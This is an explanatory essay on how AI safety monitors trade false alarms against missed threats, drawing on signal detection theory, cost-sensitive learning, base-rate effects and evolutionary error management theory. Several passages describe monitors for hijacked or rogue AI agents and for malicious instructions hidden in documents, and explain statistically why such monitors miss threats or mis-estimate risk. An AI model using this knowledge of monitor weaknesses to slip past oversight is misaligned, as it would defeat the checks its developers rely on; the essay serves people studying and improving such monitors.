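# AI safety monitors and the choice between false alarms and missed threats

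## Two kinds of error, thresholds and rare threats

An AI monitor is an automated system that scores the requests, outputs or actions of an AI system for danger and can raise an alarm. Developers use monitors to catch people who want a model's help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack, and models that are themselves doing harm, for instance after an attacker has hijacked them. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, distinguish two designs. A text monitor is a second language model that reads what the first one receives and writes. An activation monitor, or probe, is a far smaller classifier that reads the first model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing each word. A probe adds little computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. But probes have tended to be less accurate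 than text monitors, so developers often use both, with a language model checking what the probe has flagged.

Depending on the system, a false alarm can mean a short wait, a worse answer or the loss of part of a security analyst's working day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 blocked a flagged request, notified the user and sent the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users of a later model can turn this switching off, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation. OpenAI holds some requests about cybersecurity or biology for additional safety checks, and the user can wait or retry with a faster model that may be less capable. On its developer platform, OpenAI may also limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious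 activity. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies a setting in which a monitor scores the finished session of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email or payment services), and an alarm sends the record to a security analyst.

Whatever the alarm triggers, each case the monitor scores ends in one of four ways:

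| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Real threat** | Hit | Miss (false negative) |
| **Harmless case** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass |

The hit rate is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is the share that don't. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. None of these rates measures how common real threats are among all cases. That is the base rate, and it causes most of the trouble with monitors for rare dangers.

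### Signal detection theory

Statisticians and psychologists developed the standard account of such judgements, signal detection theory, in the early 1950s. Threats get higher scores than harmless cases on average, but the evidence is noisy, so some harmless requests look alarming and some attacks look harmless. A plot of how often each score occurs therefore shows two overlapping bell curves, with harmless cases on the left and threats on the right. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds a fixed value, called the threshold. The hit rate is the share of threats to the right of the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases to the right of it.

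Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a worked case. The harmless curve has its peak at 0 and the threat curve at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold stands at 0.5. The hit rate is then 93.3% and the false alarm rate 30.9%. Sliding the threshold along the same two curves gives the following:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
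|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.1% |

Each step down the table reduces false alarms but increases misses. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors, because the curves overlap by a fixed amount. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which is 2 here. If a better monitor had a d′ of 3, a threshold of 1.25 would give a hit rate of 96.0% and a false alarm rate of 10.6%, both better than in the original case.

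Real monitors differ in the same way. Alfano and colleagues set their probe and a text monitor to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and the text monitor caught 72.7%. Because both monitors had the same limit on false alarms, the gap suggests a difference in sensitivity.

Response bias is the other half of the theory: a leaning toward "threat" or "no threat", measured separately from sensitivity. Both can be calculated from one pair of rates. Let H be the hit rate, F the false alarm rate, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

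d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where c is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point at which the two curves cross. A negative c means a leaning toward raising the alarm. In the worked case c is −0.5.

A difference in threshold can look like a difference in the ability to discriminate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a memory test, half of whose items they have seen before. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, the other 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The first looks better, with 84% of answers correct against 74%, but both have a d′ of 2, meaning they distinguish old items from new equally well and differ only in threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists were disturbed in 1949 to find that they classified the same X-ray differently, and that differing response biases later turned out to be part of the reason. Radiologists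 were then told to go through all the images with a liberal threshold and re-examine the positive ones with a conservative threshold. AI monitoring works in much the same way when a language model re-examines what a probe has flagged.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's hit rate against its false alarm rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve, while increasing its sensitivity raises the whole curve. The area under the curve (AUROC in machine-learning papers) equals the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an area of 1. If the scores for threats and harmless cases form two equally wide bell curves with a d′ of 2, the area is 0.92.

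The bell curves are an idealisation. If the two curves have different spreads, d′ varies with the threshold and no longer measures sensitivity alone. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal spreads as particularly suspect. Departures from the ideal shape matter more for AI monitors than for memory tests, because a monitor of heavy traffic needs a threshold far out in the tail of the harmless curve, where a small departure can change the false alarm rate by a large factor.

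### Acting under unequal costs

Signal detection theory describes the possible thresholds, but choosing one requires judging how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed threat. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) addresses this problem for machine learning, where different mistakes carry different penalties. The rule for a single alarm takes only a few lines to derive.

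Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, that a false alarm costs C_FA and that a miss costs C_M. A case has probability p of being a threat. Raising the alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Staying silent is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M

which rearranges to

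p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the monitor should raise the alarm for anything more likely than not to be a threat. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1%, and a monitor that follows the rule perfectly will flag many cases that are 98% likely to be harmless. This is rational. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, give fire alarms as an example of this bias, which may increase the number of errors while reducing the total harm they cause. They argue that natural selection has biased human judgement toward whichever error was less harmful over evolutionary history.

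Anthropic followed the same reasoning with Claude Fable 5, deliberately setting its classifiers to flag some requests that were probably benign. It called the range of harmless requests flagged this way a "safety margin". This margin was very wide for biology at first. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and justifies the false alarms on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic.

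The rule requires a probability, but a monitor's score may not be one. A score is calibrated if it equals the probability of a threat, so that P(threat | score = s) = s for every s. For example, one in ten cases scored 0.1 would be a threat. Calibration is separate from sensitivity. Halving every calibrated score would leave the ranking of cases, and so the ROC curve, unchanged, but the scores would no longer be the probabilities that the rule requires.

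Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested several models built to output a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. They grouped the scores into ten bands and measured the average gap between the scores and the actual share of positives across the bands. For one model, Jev, the gap was 0.034 on one collection of harmful and harmless prompts and 0.183 on another. A developer who had checked only the first collection would have had good reason to trust the scores, but would have overestimated their accuracy on the second.

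An equivalent form of the rule brings the base rate into the open. Write π for the base rate. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is from a threat than from a harmless case, which on the bell curves is the height of the right-hand curve at that score divided by the height of the left-hand one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a threat after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Substituting this into the rule gives

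likelihood ratio > (C_FA / C_M) × (1 − π) / π.

A monitor should require stronger evidence before raising an alarm when threats are rarer, but it can accept weaker evidence when a missed threat would do more harm. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) observe that base rates and the harm from each kind of error affect the best threshold only through a single combined ratio. If the odds of a threat halve and the harm from a miss doubles, the best threshold stays the same.

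This form also explains why a score calibrated on test data is no longer calibrated on live traffic, where threats are much rarer. Harmful prompts made up 44% and 67% of the two test sets Messoudi and Mansar used to evaluate Jev. On a test set that is half threats, a calibrated score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous, the same likelihood ratio gives a chance of a threat of about one in 11,000.

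### Rare threats

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges and ten of them are dangerous. Its monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% and catches 90% of threats, which is good by most standards.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **Harmless** | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

The alarm precision, the share of alarms that are about real threats, is 9 in roughly 10,009, or about one in 1,100. Catching the tenth threat would barely change this, because precision here depends mainly on the false alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real, with nine hits, that rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.0009%. A stricter threshold on the same monitor could reduce the false alarms to nine, but if the monitor's scores follow the two bell curves, it would then catch only two or three of the ten threats.

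Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. This monitor is right in 99.0% of cases, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.999% and would be worthless. The area under the ROC curve does not reveal the problem either, since it is about 0.995 here, close to perfect. Both axes of the curve are shares within a row of the table, so the base rate does not affect the area. The area also gives equal weight to every part of the false alarm axis, including the range from 20% to 50%, where nobody would run a monitor on live traffic. The range that matters for this service, below 0.01%, is one ten-thousandth of the axis.

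Abbasi and colleagues measured how the rarity of attacks affects detectors of hijacked agents. In the eleven published evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. They calculated that if only 2% of sessions were attacked, a detector with an area under the curve of 0.879 would have an alarm precision of 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one, and would flag about 200 of every 1,000 sessions. Its precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless sessions alone and 3.9% against harmless sessions chosen to be hard, so an alarm precision means little without a description of the harmless cases used to calculate it.

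Other researchers have begun to report precision at a stated base rate. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for rogue agents, 8.1% of test cases are rogue. At that base rate, a monitor with a hit rate of 95.4% and a false alarm rate of 5.6% has a precision of 60%. Another monitor catches 86% of the rogue cases but also flags 78% of the harmless ones. Its precision is 8.9%, so a case it flags is hardly more likely to be rogue than one picked at random. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical behaviour, uses the psychologists' term "base-rate fallacy" for overlooking the base rate's effect on precision. None of the models it tested met its lenient standard of at most 25% misses and at least 70% precision at a base rate of 8%.

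A base rate of 8% is also high. If only one case in 100,000 were rogue, the better *StepShield* monitor would raise about 5,900 false alarms for each true one, assuming its error rates stayed the same. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of the sessions a security team audits. Not knowing the share is as much of a problem as its being small, because precision at low base rates is almost proportional to it.

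The monitor in the million-exchange example may still be a good one. Catching nine threats justifies 10,000 false alarms if a miss is more than about 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for help with a biological weapon. That figure is an average over all the alarms. For the least suspicious flagged cases, right at the threshold, the bell-curve model gives a likelihood ratio of only 6.6, so flagging them is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 15,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

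When is it right to lean this far toward false alarms, given that both the costs and the base rate are uncertain? The calculation also assumes that people pay as much attention to the 10,009th alarm as to the first. How much of the benefit disappears with alarm fatigue, when people respond less to alarms because nearly all of them are false? And since language models now do much of the judging, does their training give them biases toward one error or the other, like those that error management theory attributes to evolution?

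## The evolutionary argument for leaning toward false alarms

Error management theory applies the arithmetic of unequally harmful errors to natural selection. Haselton and Buss proposed it to explain why men and women misread each other's intentions in predictable directions. In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), Haselton and Nettle formulated it mathematically and applied it to many other biases, from the fear of snakes to excessive optimism.

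The argument has three premises. First, an animal cannot remove all uncertainty about threats. A stick shares many features with a snake, so a rule that makes the animal jump at fewer sticks also makes it overlook more snakes. Second, one of the two errors does more harm than the other, and this remains true over many generations. Third, selection depends on how much the errors reduce the number of surviving offspring, rather than on how many errors the animal makes. If all three premises hold, animals that lean toward the less harmful error leave more descendants, even if they are wrong more often.

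Haselton and Buss treat the second premise as nearly always true, since two errors will hardly ever have done exactly the same harm. But this guarantees only that some lean is best. Its size and direction depend on the base rate and on how much harm each error did to our ancestors, which nobody can measure. In Haselton and Nettle's example, sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and jumping away from a stick does one unit of harm. If overlooking a snake does little more harm than that, the animal should lean toward overlooking snakes. If it does 50 units, the animal should jump even when the odds are about 50 to 1 that the object is a stick. Given how common sticks are, the animal reaches those odds when the evidence is more than five times as probable from a stick as from a snake.

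### The smoke detector principle

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse makes the same argument about the body's defences, such as pain, fever, cough, vomiting and panic. These defences do little harm compared with the harm they prevent, so a well-adjusted body should trigger them far more often than it needs to. Nesse and the biologist George Williams called this the smoke detector principle in 1994, because smoke detectors also lean toward false alarms.

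Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), works through an example. An impala hears a noise behind a bush that is too loud for a mouse but might not be a lion. A panicked flight costs 300 kcal, whether or not there is a lion. An attack on an impala that stays costs 300,000 kcal on average, and flight prevents all of it. If p is the probability of a lion, the impala should flee when

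300 < p × 300,000, which means p > 0.001.

Out of 1,000 flights at this threshold, 999 will be false alarms. Nesse recalls that he "could not at first believe" his calculations.

The figure of 999 applies only to noises exactly at the threshold. An impala that follows the rule also flees from louder noises, which are more likely to be lions, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all its flights. Nesse (2018) overlooks this in *The smoke detector principle*. In the paper's example, fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack counts as a loss of 10,000, which puts the threshold at 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but 99% is the upper limit.

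The gap between the average and the limit depends on the base rate and on sensitivity. The table below still assumes that a missed threat is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, and it assumes bell curves with a d′ of 2. The first two rows are Nesse's own cases, and the third applies his figures to an impala that hears one lion for every 999 harmless noises.

| Share of noises made by lions | Lions fled from | Harmless noises fled from | Share of flights that are false alarms |
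|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9996% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 91.3% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 99.5% |

In the last row, the rarity of lions exactly cancels out the harm they do, so the best threshold is halfway between the two peaks. The impala has about 188 false alarms for each lion it escapes, which is less than a fifth of 999. It has no response bias in the sense of signal detection theory (c = 0). A monitor can therefore have very low alarm precision without leaning toward alarms.

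The same row illustrates the third premise. To make as few errors as possible, the impala would flee only from noises that were more likely than not to be lions. It would then misjudge 0.1% of noises instead of 16%, but it would escape fewer than 1% of lions, and its average loss per noise would be 298 kcal, compared with 95 kcal at the best threshold. Fleeing from every noise and ignoring every noise would each lead to an average loss of 300 kcal, so nearly all of the saving comes from the impala's ability to tell lions from other animals.

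Nesse seems to underrate that ability. He calculates that raising d′ from 2 to 4 in the 10% row cuts the share of flights that are false alarms from 89% to 65%. He calls this a small improvement and writes that the false alarm rate would stay the same. But the share can fall to 65% only if the false alarm rate falls from 91% to 21%, which would spare the impala more than three-quarters of its unnecessary flights. Better discrimination is therefore valuable even when a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm.

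These numbers are illustrations. Nesse found no data on how strongly the cues that trigger real defences overlap with harmless ones, and he notes that the harm from failing to flee is hard to estimate. His best evidence is that doctors routinely suppress pain, fever and cough, usually without doing harm, as one would expect if most instances of these defences are unnecessary. There are exceptions, such as drugs against diarrhoea, which are harmful in infections with *Shigella*, the bacterium that causes dysentery. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the drugs would also usually be safe if the body simply overreacted and gained nothing by it.

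Nesse also describes two ways caution can go wrong. One is a feedback loop in which people who have a panic attack tend to react as if they had met a real danger, which lowers their threshold for panic and makes further attacks more likely. The other is that small losses add up. Many towns forbid parking next to fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a particular day is below 1 in 100,000. Nesse suspects that these towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

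### Evidence from judgements of sexual interest

Haselton and Buss tested the theory on dating. They argue that an ancestral man lost more by missing a willing partner than by pursuing an unwilling one, so the theory predicts that men overestimate women's sexual interest. It also predicts that women underestimate men's commitment, a bias nobody had looked for, because an ancestral woman lost more by trusting a man who then left her with a child than by doubting one who would have stayed.

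In their first study, 217 undergraduates rated statements about men and women on seven-point scales. Women agreed more strongly than men did that men avoid commitment (4.52 against 3.96), while the sexes did not differ significantly in their views of women's commitment. Men saw more sexual interest than women did in behaviour such as smiling at someone at a party (3.70 against 3.39). But they saw more of it in both sexes, so the result did not show a bias about women in particular. The questionnaire was also flawed, because the questions about men always came first and every statement about commitment was about avoiding it.

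A second study, of 289 undergraduates, corrected these flaws and added self-reports. Nobody can observe a person's intentions directly, but Haselton and Buss reasoned that women might understate their own sexual interest and overstate other women's, so the truth would lie between the two ratings. They counted men's ratings of women as a possible error only if they fell outside that range, and they treated women's ratings of men the same way. The scale ran from −3 to 3.

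| | Rating by the opposite sex | Rating of others by the same sex | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women's sexual interest** | 0.12 | −0.34 | −1.69 |
| **Men's commitment** | −1.27 | −0.99 | 0.55 |

Men's ratings of women's sexual interest and women's ratings of men's commitment fell outside the range, in the predicted directions. Men's ratings of women's commitment and women's ratings of men's sexual interest, for which the theory had predicted no error, fell inside it. The standard is loose, however, because women's two ratings of women's sexual interest are 1.35 points apart, about three times the distance from men's rating to the nearer one.

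Haselton and Buss also predicted that men would not overestimate the sexual interest of their sisters, who are not potential partners. The 59 men in this analysis did rate their sisters far lower than other women (−1.03 against 0.02). But the 72 women with brothers showed an even larger drop between other men and their brothers (1.37 against −0.50), which the theory had not predicted. A general reluctance to think of siblings in sexual terms would explain both results.

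Other researchers have questioned whether men make an error. In *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?*, Perilloux and Kurzban (2015) replicated the usual difference in ratings and found that men kept to their ratings even when they had an incentive. Perilloux and Kurzban suggest that men may be about right and that women understate their intentions.

Dolan (2021) reports in *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought* that Brandner, Pohlman and Brase used measures from signal detection theory. They asked 85 people, and then another 271, to read short descriptions of behaviour and estimate how much sexual interest it conveyed. Men did not overestimate it, and both sexes tended to underestimate it. Earlier studies had subtracted a partner's actual interest from the interest a person perceived. With this method, if both sexes guess too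 low but men guess closer to the truth, men score higher, and their greater accuracy looks like overestimation. Brandner acknowledges that a few sentences of description are a poor substitute for a real conversation.

For *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest*, Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2019) arranged 3,850 three-minute speed dates among 1,226 students, who rated their own sexual interest and their partner's on seven-point scales. At the same level of actual interest from a partner, men perceived 0.44 points more than women did. That gap shrank to 0.03 points, which was not statistically significant, once the analysis accounted for the raters' own interest, their openness to casual sex and how attractive they thought they were. The raters' own interest had the largest effect, nearly seven times that of their partner's actual interest. Men seemed to perceive more interest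 largely because they were more interested themselves.

Lee and colleagues see this as a problem for error management theory, which does not predict that people project their own feelings onto others. They doubt the possible reply that selection produced the lean through projection, because selection could have shifted men's estimates directly, without evolving a new link between feeling interest and perceiving it. One of their results does fit the theory. People who were more open to casual sex, who have the most to lose from a missed opportunity, perceived more interest. Lee and colleagues also cite a preregistered study by Murray and others that supports the view that men overestimate interest.

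The newest test partly contradicted the theory. Baca, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-sex and intrasexual theory of mind*, asked 710 adults about the sexual desires of typical men and women, and expected to find men's overestimation there too. Stewart-Williams reports in *Mindreading Mishaps* that men and women both overestimated how many partners the average woman wants, and by the same amount. The difference between men's and women's ratings of sexual interest is fairly well established, but it is weak evidence that natural selection produced a bias toward the less harmful error.

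### Biased behaviour and biased belief

Hearing is a clearer example than dating because an experimenter knows exactly where a sound comes from. Haselton and Nettle describe experiments by John Neuhoff and colleagues with loudspeakers that moved along cables. Listeners judged sounds that grew louder to be moving faster than matched sounds that grew quieter, and to be closer when both were the same distance away. Neuhoff attributes this to the fact that preparing too early for an approaching object wastes a little effort, while preparing too late can be fatal.

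McKay and Efferson think this explanation is incomplete (*The Subtleties of Error Management*, 2010). A listener who knew exactly when an object would arrive could step aside early, and would do better than one who misjudged the arrival. The danger of being late justifies moving early, but it doesn't justify believing that the object is closer than it is. Robert Kurzban drew a similar conclusion from his study of sexual interest, telling Medical Xpress (2014) that "you're just better off being right as much as possible".

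McKay and Efferson argue that the word "bias" had been used for two different things. Behaviour is biased if someone makes one kind of error more often than the other, while belief is biased if it differs systematically from what a perfect reasoner, using Bayes' theorem, would conclude from the same evidence.

An animal or a person can behave in a biased way without holding a biased belief. Suppose that 2% of the women a man meets would welcome his advances, that he knows this, and that an approach is worth the risk of rejection whenever its chance of success is above 1%. He will approach every woman he meets, and 98% of them will reject him. An observer might conclude that he overestimates his appeal, even though his estimate is correct. Nesse's impala can likewise flee from a noise while correctly judging that there is almost certainly no lion.

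Haselton and Nettle blur this distinction when they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". McKay and Efferson object that if error management theory is only about behaviour, it is a version of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, which dates from the 1940s. They agree that selection should favour biased behaviour, but they don't think this is a new idea.

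Their model shows how weak a belief can be and still lead to action. A person decides whether to act against a possible danger, and usually, but not always, chooses the option with the better expected payoff. Let z be the cost ratio. To act at least 90% of the time, the person must believe that the probability of danger is above

k / (1 + z)

where k depends on how erratic the person's choices are. If they are not erratic at all, k is 1 and the formula is the ordinary threshold rule for a single alarm. In McKay and Efferson's illustration k is about 1.73, which gives:

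| Cost ratio | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum belief** | 87% | 58% | 29% | 16% | 8% |

The minimum belief falls mostly at small cost ratios. Raising the ratio from 1 to 5 lowers the minimum belief by 58 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 20 lowers the belief by only another 21. A moderate cost ratio is therefore enough to make people with accurate beliefs look very biased.

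We can also infer little from behaviour about which belief caused it. Someone may act more readily because they think danger is more likely, because they think a miss would be worse, or because they are more confident that misses and false alarms do unequal harm in this situation. An increase in one of these can even outweigh a decrease in another.

The theory makes a distinct claim only if it also assumes that something prevents accurate belief. McKay and Efferson suggest that the brain circuitry for perfect reasoning might require too many resources. If listeners can't avoid some error in judging when an object will arrive, it is better to expect it too early than too late. Selection could then favour a distorted belief because of the behaviour it leads to.

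An experiment can demonstrate such a distortion only if accurate and distorted beliefs lead to different behaviour. McKay and Efferson discuss a computer game by Wilke and Barrett in which players searched for resources such as fruit and guessed before each attempt whether it would succeed. The players expected streaks, although the outcomes were equivalent to coin tosses. But every way of guessing coin tosses earns the same on average, so a player who knew there were no streaks had no reason to guess differently. If successes and failures had tended to alternate, players who expected streaks would have lost money.

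The research on sexual interest partly meets this standard. In an early experiment by Antonia Abbey, hidden observers watched the same conversations, and the men perceived more sexual interest in the women who were talking than the female observers did. McKay and Efferson accept that this suggests a difference in belief, since both groups had the same evidence. They add that men and women might have started with different expectations, each reasonable given their past experience.

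Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues reply in *The evolution of error* (2013) by proposing constraints of the kind the theory needs. Brains cannot accurately track how likely and how harmful every error is, and complex calculations are themselves prone to error. A built-in distortion might use fewer resources, work faster or evolve more easily from existing brain machinery. Selection also works in small steps, so a distorted belief can persist if every step toward a better solution would at first make the animal worse off.

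These constraints are plausible, but Johnson and colleagues do not link any particular bias to any particular constraint. They also point to more than a dozen studies, in fields from animal behaviour to international relations, that reached the logic of error management, mostly without citing one another. This is better evidence for the reasoning about which error does more harm than for the claim that beliefs are distorted. In one of these studies, Foster and Kokko model superstition in animals and deliberately assume nothing about what the animals believe.

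Johnson and colleagues also note that evolved biases can persist after the consequences of errors have changed, and then do damage in modern conditions. The developer of an AI monitor can often avoid this problem. If the monitor's scores are calibrated, the developer can move the threshold when the consequences change, without making the scores less accurate. The argument for distorted scores applies only where the developer can't obtain calibrated ones.

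### Repeated decisions

All of these arguments treat each decision in isolation. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can give the wrong answer about the effect of the base rate. According to the standard theory, an animal should flee more readily where predators are more common. Nesse similarly writes that each new attack should lower an animal's threshold for panic.

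In the model by Trimmer and colleagues, an animal repeatedly chooses whether to forage or flee. It uses one unit of energy in each period and gains two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if it runs out of energy, and it can reproduce once it has ten units. Trimmer and colleagues calculate the harm from each error, rather than assuming it, using the animal's chance of surviving to reproduce. For an animal with five units, when predators are present 10% of the time, that chance is 90% after foraging safely and 86% after fleeing. A false alarm therefore lowers the chance by about 5 percentage points, while a miss kills the animal and so lowers it from 86% to zero.

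In this model, an animal should require stronger evidence before fleeing when predators are more common. Fleeing only postpones the danger, because the animal must still eat later, when it will have less energy and face just as many predators. Where predators are rare, it can flee from a suspicious noise and make up for the lost food during the many safe periods. Under the threshold rule, more danger makes any given noise more likely to be a predator, but it also makes a false alarm more harmful relative to a miss, and here the second effect is larger.

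This reversal disappears, and the standard result returns, if fleeing uses no energy. The same happens if the danger is likely to pass soon, because waiting then helps. If the animal can also die from causes it cannot prevent, such as disease, it should become warier at first and then bolder as predators become more common. Trimmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which cichlid fish that had lived with high risk reacted less strongly to chemical alarm cues than fish that had lived with low risk. They describe the evidence from such studies as somewhat mixed.

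The model suggests that the standard rule applies when an AI monitor's false alarm only makes a user wait, because the monitor is still just as able to catch the next threat. A false alarm that takes up an analyst's time is more like the impala's flight, because the analyst has less time for later alarms. In that case, if attacks became more common and stayed common, the best response might be to require stronger evidence for each alarm.

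## Deciding how far a monitor should lean

The developer of an AI monitor can make it lean toward false alarms in four ways. The simplest is to set a low threshold, so that the monitor still estimates the probability of a threat accurately but raises the alarm even when that probability is low. The developer can instead give threats extra weight in training, which makes the estimates themselves too high. If the monitor is a language model that answers only "block" or "allow", the developer can instruct it to block when in doubt. Finally, the developer can widen the forbidden category, for instance by banning all questions about viruses to stop the few about making one deadlier.

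A developer with accurate scores has good reason to leave them accurate and bias only the decision to act on them, even if evolution had to distort animals' beliefs to make them cautious. This keeps the threshold easy to adjust and lets one score serve several alarms with different thresholds, such as one that blocks a user and one that only triggers a closer look.

### Weighting the training examples

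On paper, weighting the training examples is equivalent to moving the threshold. Suppose that a learning method produces classifiers that answer "threat" when the estimated probability exceeds p₀, and the developer wants an alarm at a different probability, p*. Elkan proved that the developer should multiply the number of harmless training examples by

[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀].

Suppose a developer wants a classifier with a built-in cut-off of 0.5 to raise the alarm at a probability of 0.01. The developer can train it on every threat but only about one in 99 of the harmless examples, chosen at random. This multiplies the odds of a threat by 99 for every kind of case. A case with a true probability of 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99, which become 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5. The new classifier therefore raises the alarm for exactly the cases that an accurate one would score above 0.01.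 The developer can also keep every example and give each threat 99 times the weight of a harmless one, as the *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, explains.

The equivalence holds for true probabilities, but a real classifier has to estimate them, and discarding 98 of every 99 harmless examples leaves it less to learn from. Elkan also argued that changing the balance has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. He recommended learning from the data as they are and accounting for the severity of each kind of error afterwards. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) points out that a rebalanced classifier makes the right decisions at the chosen threshold but gives biased probabilities.

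Weighting can also make a classifier learn less. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to classify chest X-rays, assuming that errors on pneumonia cases matter 99 times as much as errors on others. They trained some networks with that weighting and others without it, then adjusted the unweighted networks' outputs by formula. They judged both groups by the weighted loss, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities that counts each pneumonia case 99 times. The loss averaged 0.805 for weighted training and 0.749 for adjustment afterwards, and all five adjusted runs had a lower loss than any of the five weighted runs.

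They attribute this to heavy weights flattening the output. With a weight of 99, a network should output 92% when the true probability of pneumonia is 10%, and 99% when it is 50%, so it gains little by learning to tell the two cases apart.

This is a modest reason to prefer the threshold. The final diagnoses improved by about 6% for pneumonia but not at all for two of the three other conditions. The X-ray task also had many categories, and earlier studies had found little difference in two-category tasks, which are closer to separating threats from harmless cases. Autor and colleagues add that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and a monitor for rare threats mostly estimates very low probabilities.

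### When an accurate score is not available

A threshold of 0.01 works as intended only if scores near 0.01 are accurate. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. Hu corrected each model's scores by dividing their log-odds by a constant, which ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 across the models. This reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. A raw score of 0.01 becomes a probability of 15% with the smallest constant and 38% with the largest. A developer who trusted the raw scores would therefore have set a far less cautious threshold than intended. The correction doesn't change any decision at a cut-off of 0.5, so a developer who checked only those decisions would not have noticed the problem.

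Some monitors have no usable score, because the companies that host large models often don't reveal the probabilities behind an answer. Changing the instructions is then the main way left to adjust how far the monitor leans. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) search for instructions that let through as much harmless traffic as possible while keeping the miss rate below a cap. They generate candidate instructions, count how many attacks each one misses in a separate set, and calculate an upper limit on its true miss rate. They then pick the candidate that passes the most harmless cases among those whose limit is below the cap.

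In one test, GPT-4o mini looked for malicious instructions hidden in documents. Tightening the cap on missed attacks from 30% to 10% reduced the share of harmless documents that passed from 86% to 58%. The 10% cap did not require such a large drop. The stricter instructions missed only 2% of attacks, so they leaned much further toward flagging than necessary. A simpler search under the same cap found instructions that passed 84% of harmless documents. Wording gives only coarse control over the lean, and irrelevant details can affect it. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the lean reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and test.

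A shortage of real threats is harder to work around. To be 90% confident that a monitor's miss rate is below 1%, a developer has to test it on at least 230 representative threats, and the monitor has to catch every one. If ten exchanges in a million are dangerous, someone would have to find every threat in about 23 million exchanges to collect 230.

Messoudi and Mansar cap a different quantity, the share of threats among the cases that pass. When they used the cap itself as the threshold, which would be safe if the scores were calibrated, the share exceeded the cap in 42% of the settings they could assess. When they used a statistical test to approve only thresholds with enough evidence behind them, it exceeded the cap in 7.8%. Under a 5% cap, however, the test approved a threshold for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset, and in the other 37 the system defaulted to treating every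 case as a threat. This kind of cap also makes little sense for rare dangers, because if one case in 100,000 is a threat, a monitor that never raises an alarm meets a 5% cap.

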